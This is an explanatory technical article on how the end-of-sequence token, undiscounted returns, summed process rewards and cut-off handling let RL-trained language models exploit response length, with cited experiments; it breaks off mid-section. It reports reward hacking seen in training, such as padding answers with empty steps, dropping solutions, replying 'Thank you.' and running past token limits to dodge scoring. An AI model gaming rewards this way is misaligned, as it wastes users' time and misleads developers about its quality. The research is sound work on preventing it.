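# How variable response length and the end-of-sequence token enable length exploitation in language model training

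## Text generation as a sequence of decisions that ends with a stop token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which prints nothing and ends the response when it is drawn. The length of a response therefore depends on the model's probabilities, and training that changes those probabilities can also change the length.

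Once a model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Answers often grow longer during this training. The added text is sometimes useful, such as when it checks a calculation. But a model can also gain reward through length without a matching gain in quality, which is called length exploitation or, by some researchers, verbosity hacking.

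### One answer, two descriptions

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital is Paris." If each word is one token, the reply has six tokens: four words, the full stop and the EOS token.

Researchers can describe this reply as six decisions in a token-level Markov decision process (MDP). MDPs are the standard formalism of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The transition appends that token to the state. It is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model, called the policy and written $\pi$, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Emitting the EOS token is the stop action. In Han and Hu's (2026) *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, it leads to an absorbing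 state, which the process never leaves and which yields no reward.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For example, if the six tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reply has a probability of about 0.18. The last factor, 0.7, is the probability of stopping after "Paris." The other 0.3 belongs to tokens that would continue the reply, perhaps with a sentence about the Seine. Earlier states also have stop probabilities, but these are normally close to zero in the middle of a sentence.

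A response can also end without a stop action. Developers set a token limit, and generation halts there whether or not the model has finished. Han and Hu need a guarantee that generation terminates, because otherwise the expected reward is not well defined. Developers also choose how to reward a response that is cut off. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) send the unfinished text to the answer checker. ThinkPrune, a method Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds its limit.

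The other description is the bandit view, named after the slot machine. It treats the whole response as a single action that earns a single reward and ends the episode. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training with rule-based rewards, calls this the response-level MDP. In this view, "The capital is Paris." is one action with a probability of 0.18, and the version that goes on about the Seine is also one action, even though it took more decisions to generate.

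When the reward depends on the finished response, treating the response as one action gives the same objective as the token-level MDP, and so the same best policy. Han and Hu show that the expected reward per response equals the expected sum of token rewards. However, only the token-level MDP represents stopping as a choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers commonly fit the reward as if a response were one action and then optimise token by token.

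### Returns and rewards

The return is the sum of the rewards over one response. Counted from position $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, it is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at token $k$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Usually every reward is zero except the last. If the checker accepts "Paris", the six rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$ the return is 1 from every position; with $\gamma=0.9$ it would be only 0.59 from the first token. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models use $\gamma=1$, which makes the return undiscounted. A correct answer of six tokens and a correct answer of six thousand then earn the same.

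The final reward is often a correctness reward, which comes from an automatic check rather than a learned model. For mathematics, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the right final answer and 0 otherwise. For program code, the check can be a set of unit tests. Ayoub and colleagues observe that under a 0/1 reward, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of answering correctly.

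Most requests have no such check, and for these developers train a reward model. People, or another AI system, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

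Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Scores of 2 and 1 give a predicted probability of about 73% that people pick the higher-scoring response, as do scores of 12 and 11. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant for each prompt.

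Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as an equivalence: two rewards that differ by a function of the prompt alone imply the same preferences, and they also lead to the same best policy under the KL-regularised objective given below. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of −3 need not mean a bad answer. (A constant paid at every token is another matter, because it adds up with length.)

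The formula has no term for length either. If judges tend to pick the longer of two equally good answers, the fitted score will rise with length even when quality is held fixed, which makes the reward length-biased.

### The objective and three algorithms

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to the text it learned from. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL-regularised objective is

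$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the response, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and the first term averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the policy's average value of the response's log-ratio, which splits into one log-ratio per token:

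$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the invented example, suppose training raised the stop probability after "Paris." from 0.5 to 0.7 and left the other five token probabilities unchanged. The log-ratios for those five tokens are zero, and the log-ratio for the stop token is $\log 1.4$, or about 0.34. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for this reply is 0.034. Correctness rewards remove the concern about an unreliable reward model, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty by setting $\beta=0$.

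Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, was the standard algorithm in the early work with reward models. It samples responses from the current policy, estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each token (how much better things went than a baseline) and maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when sampled. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The baseline comes from a second network, which predicts the return from each state. In the usual version for language models the KL penalty sits inside the reward: each token pays $\beta$ times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The advantages therefore already contain the penalty.

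Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the second network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response, the EOS token included, receives the same advantage. The objective is the average, over the $G$ responses, of

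$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence at one token. It equals $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model, and it is never negative. The penalty is part of the loss, not the advantage, and the factor $1/|y_i|$ divides each response's contribution by its length.

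Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. They solve this for the reward and get $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the recorded pairs:

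$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens of its response, with no division by length.

### Length exploitation and its possible causes

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially response length, its most common form. But responses that grow longer during training don't prove reward hacking. Yang and colleagues say that more tokens give a model more room to reason and correct itself, which can raise accuracy on hard problems. Distinguishing reward hacking from useful reasoning requires a comparison that tests whether quality holds up when length does not grow.

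*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used a reward model to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. Under ordinary GRPO, the average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant that rescales the rewards within each group to discourage needless length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Its gains were comparable to ordinary GRPO's or larger, so improving the model did not require doubling the length of its answers.

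Responses can also get longer without increasing the reward. If wrong answers get longer under a correctness reward, they still score zero. Strictly speaking, this is length inflation but not length exploitation, though the two look alike on a plot of length against training steps.

A length-biased reward is enough to produce exploitation, even in the bandit view. If the longer of two equally good answers scores 2 and the shorter scores 1, any method that maximises reward will favour the longer one. It is less clear whether generating text token by token makes this worse, or lengthens answers even when the reward is neutral. Four mechanisms might have one of these effects.

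In text generation, the policy determines how long an episode lasts, as Yang and colleagues stress, whereas in most classic reinforcement learning the environment decides when an episode ends. The policy therefore partly controls anything that accumulates per token. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes a case in which nearly every token received a reward of zero or more and responses grew without control. The growth stopped when the whole reward was moved to the EOS token.

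The stop token is a separate entry in the model's vocabulary. In Llama 3, it is one of about 128,000 tokens, and the model can generate it at the end of any sentence. Modest changes in its probability at those points could change the length of a response a great deal while barely changing the wording of each sentence.

The KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so a longer response adds more terms to it. Whether this discourages longer responses depends on the sign of the terms and on whether the implementation puts them in the reward, as in PPO, or in the loss, as in GRPO.

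The last possible cause is in the training loss. GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, which gives a token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in length, especially among incorrect answers, to this division. They also found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list, although the PPO objective as they write it doesn't include it.

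## Theory: undiscounted rewards when the model chooses when to stop

### A constant added to every step

Suppose that every step of an episode pays an extra constant $c$. Over $T$ steps, the undiscounted return rises by $cT$. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the policy decides when the episode ends, the new objective is

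$$J_c(\pi)=J(\pi)+c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|y|\big]$$

and the constant has become a payment for length, or a charge on it if $c$ is negative.

Suppose two correct replies to the question about the capital of France are 6 and 26 tokens long, and each gets a final reward of 1. With $c=0.01$ their returns are 1.06 and 1.26, so the longer reply has the higher return. With $c=-0.01$ the returns are 0.94 and 0.74, so the shorter reply does. The stop probability controls how much per-token reward the policy accumulates. If the model stopped with the same probability $p$ at every position, its expected length would be $1/p$. Lowering $p$ from 5% to 1% would raise the expected length from 20 tokens to 100, and at $c=0.01$ the extra 80 tokens would add 0.8 to the return, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

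The constant $c$ has an effect here because a finished episode stays in the absorbing state, which gives zero reward. If that state also gave $c$ per step up to some common horizon $H$, every episode would collect $cH$ from the constant, which would again make no difference. The choice of zero therefore matters, because stopping gives up reward when ordinary steps have positive rewards and avoids a loss when they have negative ones.

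### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward, encountered this problem in simulated robots and small grid worlds. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent receives more reward when $D$ is higher. Two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

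*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-state example to show that the first formula acts as a survival bonus. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The backward move earns about zero because the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. The paper puts that reward at about 0.30 and the reward for the last move at about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77 and the other agent's is 1.06 (own calculation from the paper's values). With $\log D$ the bias reverses because every step earns a negative reward, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early, even by failing.

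Ordinary discounting is too weak to prevent the looping. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered an agent that follows the expert until the last step and then alternates between expert and non-expert moves forever. If expert moves receive a fixed positive reward and other moves receive none, looping gives a higher return than finishing whenever $\gamma\ge 1-\gamma^2$, or for any $\gamma$ above about 0.62. Practitioners normally use values close to 1.

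*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into two tests. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a terminal state. Every step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the first and move to the terminal state in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three had learned from optimal demonstrations, but their results still depended on the direction of each implementation's bias. The documentation of imitation, a software library for such methods, warns that an algorithm can succeed in some popular test tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. By default, the library gives an error if a user tries to train GAIL on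 tasks of variable length.

The repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed is to stop assuming that the absorbing state pays zero. They mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can judge it like any other state, and they define the return at the last step as

$$G_T=r_T+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\gamma^3 b+\cdots$$

where $r_T$ is the ordinary reward for that step and $b$ is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state. If the expert finishes quickly, being finished now pays, and an agent that loops forgoes that pay. (Without discounting this sum would generally not converge, so an undiscounted version would need a common horizon.)

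Jena and colleagues object that the repair does not distinguish good endings from bad ones. In three of their grid worlds, an episode can also end in failure, for instance when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava, and the repaired method settled on suboptimal policies in these worlds. They suggest the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, so that an agent moving in a loop loses on its non-expert moves what it gains on the others.

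Their objection matters for text because a language model can emit the EOS token after any text. A single reward for stopping would be the same for a finished proof and an abandoned one, so the reward has to depend on what the model has written.

### When the reward comes only with the EOS token

Most language model training already works this way, since only the finished response earns a reward. Let $R(s)$ be the score if the response ends in state $s$. With $\gamma=1$, the best achievable return from $s$ is

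$$V(s)=\max\Big\{R(s),\ \max_{a\ne \mathrm{EOS}}V(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $(s,a)$ is the text with token $a$ appended. The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of writing another token. Neither contains a cost for the token. Unrolling the recursion from the prompt gives the highest score among all possible responses, of whatever length, and that is also what the bandit view maximises. (This leaves aside the KL penalty, which can act as a cost on each token.)

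Delay therefore does not by itself change the return. The longer of two answers has a higher return only if it gets a higher score, and if the two are equal in quality, a higher score for the longer one means that the reward is length-biased. So under these conditions, neither the stop action nor the absence of a discount creates length exploitation.

Without a discount, nothing counteracts a reward model's bias toward longer responses. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every extra token of equally good text. A thousand extra tokens then add one point, and if the bias continues at all lengths, the highest-scoring response runs almost to the token limit.

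A correctness reward can also make very long answers optimal without any bias. If 10,000 more tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 90.0% to 90.1%, the policy that maximizes undiscounted reward will use them. Users may find the extra length wasteful, but it isn't exploitation because it does improve accuracy.

This analysis describes the best policy, and we can infer little from it about the path training takes. When many lengths tie, the details of the algorithm can determine which one the model ends up with.

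### Rewards added up over reasoning steps

The conclusion changes if a response earns rewards before it ends. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. The score is often an estimated probability that the step is correct. Probabilities are never negative, so summing them recreates the survival bonus.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with PPO. With a correctness reward alone, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added process rewards for each step, accuracy was 11.2% after the first epoch and training deteriorated further. Responses grew longer and contained many more steps, some just a single word or an emoji.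 One response had a return of 146.42. No step could score above 1 and the correctness reward was worth at most 5, so a return that high requires at least 142 steps (own calculation). A step that read "Step nothing" scored 0.13, which is low but still increased the return.

Gao and colleagues also tried a learned score for the whole solution, given once at the end. Accuracy stayed at 30.6%, and length changed much as it did with the correctness reward alone. The two reward models had different training targets, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but the result fits the theory. Even a scorer that judges individual steps well can produce a length-biased return if an algorithm sums its outputs, because a correct but unnecessary step still adds to the total. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise calls summation a structural bias.

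A process reward model that also gives negative scores does not avoid the problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) used one to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward model gave positive scores to introductory "thinking" steps and negative scores to mistakes in the solution that followed. With these scores summed, the model being trained learned to produce the thinking and omit the solution. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before this training.

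There are several ways to keep the total from growing with the number of steps:

- Gao and colleagues' *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero. Most steps then earn nothing and weak steps cost something.
- Their *Delta* pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, $r_k-r_{k+1}$. The second-to-last step receives its own score and the last receives none. The sum telescopes to $r_1$, however many steps the solution has.
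- Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum of the step scores. An additional step can leave the minimum unchanged or lower it, but can never raise it.

Clip and Delta together removed the damage done by the process rewards, but the small model's 31.4% on MATH was less than a point above its result with the correctness reward alone. A constant penalty per step was less reliable. Gao and colleagues tested it on artificially padded solutions and found that these could still receive more reward than the originals, as the constant-shift argument predicts when the penalty is smaller than the score of a useless step.

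Using the minimum helped more. Cheng and colleagues' model reached an average score of 49.3 with process rewards alone, and 53.3 when a tenth of the problems also had a correctness reward. But with process rewards alone, reward hacking returned around training step 270, this time as empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." These replies contain almost no reasoning steps, so there is almost nothing in them that can lower the minimum.

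Cheng and colleagues encountered termination bias in the same project when they tried subtracting an average step reward as a baseline at every step. Such a baseline usually doesn't change the best policy, but here it penalized the number of steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one enormous step. This minimized the number of steps but produced too many tokens, so a penalty has to apply to the unit that the developer wants to limit.

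Agents that use tools can show a similar pattern. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a fixed weight on process rewards. Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. The process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three of the task types, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone.

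### Discounting as a length control

With $\gamma=1$, delay doesn't change the value of the final reward. With a smaller $\gamma$, a response of $K$ tokens with final reward $R$ is worth about $\gamma^KR$, so a longer response is worth less when $R$ is positive and more when $R$ is negative. For example, with $\gamma=0.999$, a reward of +1 is worth 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. A reward of −1 is worth −0.61 and −0.14, so a model that is likely to fail gets a higher return from a longer response.

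This matters for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. In an invented example with $\gamma=0.9995$, a 100-token response scores 1 and a 1,000-token response scores 1.5. Their discounted values are 0.95 and 0.91, so the short response wins. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the discounted values become −1.90 and −0.91, so the long response wins. Yang and colleagues describe discounting as an implicit preference for shorter outputs. That holds for rewards that are never negative, but not for raw reward-model scores or schemes that give wrong answers −1.

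Correctness rewards of 0 and 1 avoid the difficulty. Ayoub and colleagues analyse this case. If $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ the average length of successful responses, then for $\gamma$ close to 1

$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

The paper proves that a policy that is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1 has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. The proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the problem. For example, suppose one policy has 90% accuracy and successful answers of 1,001 tokens, and another has 88% accuracy and successful answers of 601 tokens. By the formula, the first policy scores higher at $\gamma=0.99999$, by 0.891 to 0.875, but the second scores higher at $\gamma=0.9999$, by 0.827 to 0.810 (own calculation).

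They tested the idea by training four models with GRPO, with and without a discount. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discount (%) | Mean tokens without and with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 → 19.33 | 1,264 → 800 |
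| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 → 35.67 | 1,060 → 708 |

Responses became roughly 20% to 40% shorter in these rows with little loss of accuracy. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the exam's 30 problems. Accuracy stayed close partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only settings that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, then picked the one with the shortest answers. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

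The implementation applied the discount factor $\gamma$ only to the correctness reward and counted only reasoning tokens towards the discount. When the discount covered the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 points, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The discounts in the sweep had an effect even though $1-\gamma$ was at most $5\times10^{-7}$, at which 100 extra tokens lower the reward by only 0.00005. A likely explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four correct answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens have almost identical discounted rewards, but their normalised advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the discount (own calculation, ignoring any constant added to the denominator). If one answer in the group is wrong, the reward difference between right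 and wrong is much larger than the differences due to length. GRPO therefore applies nearly the ordering that the theorem describes, with accuracy first and length second.

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting in this setting. The two agree to first order on correct answers but differ on wrong ones, because discounting leaves a reward of zero unchanged, whereas a token penalty keeps accumulating. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, another 2,000 tokens subtract 0.2 from the reward, so the model should give up when those tokens offer less than a 20% chance of success. Under discounting, the model never gains by giving up, so a hopeless answer can go on until something else ends it.

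### What a cut-off answer earns

If the model doesn't end its response, the token limit usually does. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons for having a limit. It may be part of the task, in which case the agent should learn to finish in time and needs to know how much time remains. Or it may only make training more convenient, in which case reaching it doesn't indicate how well the agent was doing. Both occur with language models, since users may face the same limit as in training, or developers may train with a short limit to save computing time and allow longer responses later.

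The choice of treatment determines whether running out of tokens is better or worse than giving a wrong answer. Consider a group of four responses in GRPO, of which one is correct, two are wrong and one reaches the limit. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The advantages are (own calculation):

| Treatment of the cut-off response | Correct | Each wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
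| Penalty of −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Dropped from the loss, kept in the baseline | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Dropped from both | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Replaced by a predicted reward of 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

If a response that is cut off gets a reward of zero, being cut off is exactly as bad as being wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the expected reward for each prompt is then the probability of finishing within the limit times the accuracy of the responses that finish. Training can raise either factor. In Skywork's first training stage, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, around 40% of responses initially hit the limit. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. But when the model was later tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was about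 the same as before, and its average response had shrunk from 12,500 tokens to 5,400. *PAEC* (2026) notes the same implicit pressure against long responses in its own runs, which had a limit of 3,072 tokens.

A penalty gives the model a stronger incentive to finish, because any finished answer now scores higher than an unfinished one. It can also punish sound reasoning that needed more tokens, and *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance, argues that this adds noise to the reward. DAPO instead uses a *soft overlong punishment* that starts before the limit. In the published configuration, responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. The penalty then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5 instead of 1. The policy can therefore learn from finished answers that it is getting close to the limit.

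*DAPO* also tried *overlong filtering*, which drops cut-off responses from the loss. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam from 30% to 36%. The soft punishment, added after another change, raised it from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added the techniques cumulatively in a fixed order, so these results don't show what each would do alone.

kalomaze (2026), in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that filtering removes the pressure against the very behaviour that developers dislike. Users get the cut-off answers too, so training on the remainder optimises for a situation that does not occur in use. The table supports the objection. A wrong answer has a negative advantage and a dropped one has none, so where the model is likely to fail, it does better to run past the limit than to commit itself.

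When the baseline leaves out the cut-off responses as well, the incentive has a simple form. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the update follows the gradient of accuracy among finished responses (own derivation):

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{finished}]=\frac{1}{P(\text{finished})}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{finished}}\,(R-\bar R_{\text{finished}})\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

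Here $\bar R_{\text{finished}}$ is the average reward of finished responses. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are correct and 50 are wrong. If 40 of the wrong ones run past the limit instead, accuracy among finished responses rises from 50% to 83%, although the number of correct answers stays the same. When Skywork's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, accuracy among finished responses went up, overall accuracy went down, and the share of cut-off responses rose steadily. They called this a form of reward hacking. Keeping the cut-off responses in the baseline gave intermediate results, and none of the variants had better accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

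Other experiments disagree about filtering, partly because they used different length limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens training without it gave better results and shorter answers. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also reports a benefit at 8,000 tokens, and longer responses at 20,000. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) found no benefit and more cut-off responses, possibly because many of the overlong responses were repetitive and the model no longer received a negative signal for them. Plausibly, a tight limit cuts off many good answers, which filtering keeps from being penalized, while a generous limit mostly cuts off answers that were not approaching a solution. *DAPO*'s six-point gain does not fit this explanation well if its filtering run used the same generous limit as the final configuration.

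The remaining option is *bootstrapping*, in which a value network estimates the reward that the unfinished response would have earned if it had continued. Pardo and colleagues recommend it when the limit exists only for convenience in training. Using it, a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In principle, bootstrapping would keep the training limit from influencing a language model's behavior, but GRPO has no value network.

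Without discounting, bootstrapping has a further weakness. If a response repeats itself until the limit, no reward arrives, and the update only requires each state's value to equal the next state's, which any constant satisfies (own observation). A network that initially predicts 0.5 for an endless loop could therefore keep predicting 0.5, and the loop would continue to have a higher estimated return than a wrong answer.

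## Theory: how a KL-regularised optimum sets response length

Without a KL penalty, even a tiny bias toward longer responses makes the best policy's responses run to the token limit, and lengths that earn the same reward are equally good. With the penalty, there is usually a single best policy, and the reference policy and the reward together determine its response length.

### The stop rule

In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues derive this policy one token at a time. Let $V(s)$ now stand for the best achievable value from state $s$, meaning the expected final reward minus the KL penalty still to come. If token $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

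$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

When only the finished response earns a reward, emitting the EOS token pays $R(s)$ and leads to a state with value zero. This gives the stop rule:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\mathrm{EOS}\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{EOS}\mid s)}=R(s)-V(s)$$

This choice is an optimal stopping problem. In the textbook example, a house seller accepts the first offer that is at least as good as the value of waiting for a better one. The KL penalty replaces this strict rule with a probability of stopping. If the value of stopping is 0.1 below $V(s)$ and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal stop probability is $e^{-2}$ (about 14%) of the reference model's. With $\beta=0.5$, it is 82%.

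The value comes from a softened version of the earlier recursion:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{EOS}\mid s)\,e^{R(s)/\beta}+\sum_{a\ne\mathrm{EOS}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s,a)/\beta}\Big)$$

Unrolled to the end of the response, it becomes $V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$, the form that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives. One could estimate it by sampling many completions from the reference policy and averaging $e^{R/\beta}$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $V(s)$ approaches the unpenalised maximum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the gap by $\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $H$ is the largest number of remaining steps and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability. For 1,000 tokens, $p_{\min}=10^{-8}$ and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 921 (own calculation), so it is too loose to be useful for long text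 unless $\beta$ is tiny.

Adding up the token equations over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the relation on which DPO rests:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

At the KL-regularised optimum, two responses to the same prompt with the same reward have the same log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy, even if one has 6 tokens and the other 6,000. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the KL penalty as a sum over tokens, but it is not a fixed amount per token, because a position where the two policies give the same next-token probabilities adds nothing to the sum. If every response earns the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy, and response length does not change.

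### Which rewards change the length

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a formula for how much any measured quantity changes at the optimum. With length as that quantity, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[L]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(L,\ \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right)$$

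So responses get longer if length and exponentiated reward go together among the reference policy's own responses to the prompt.

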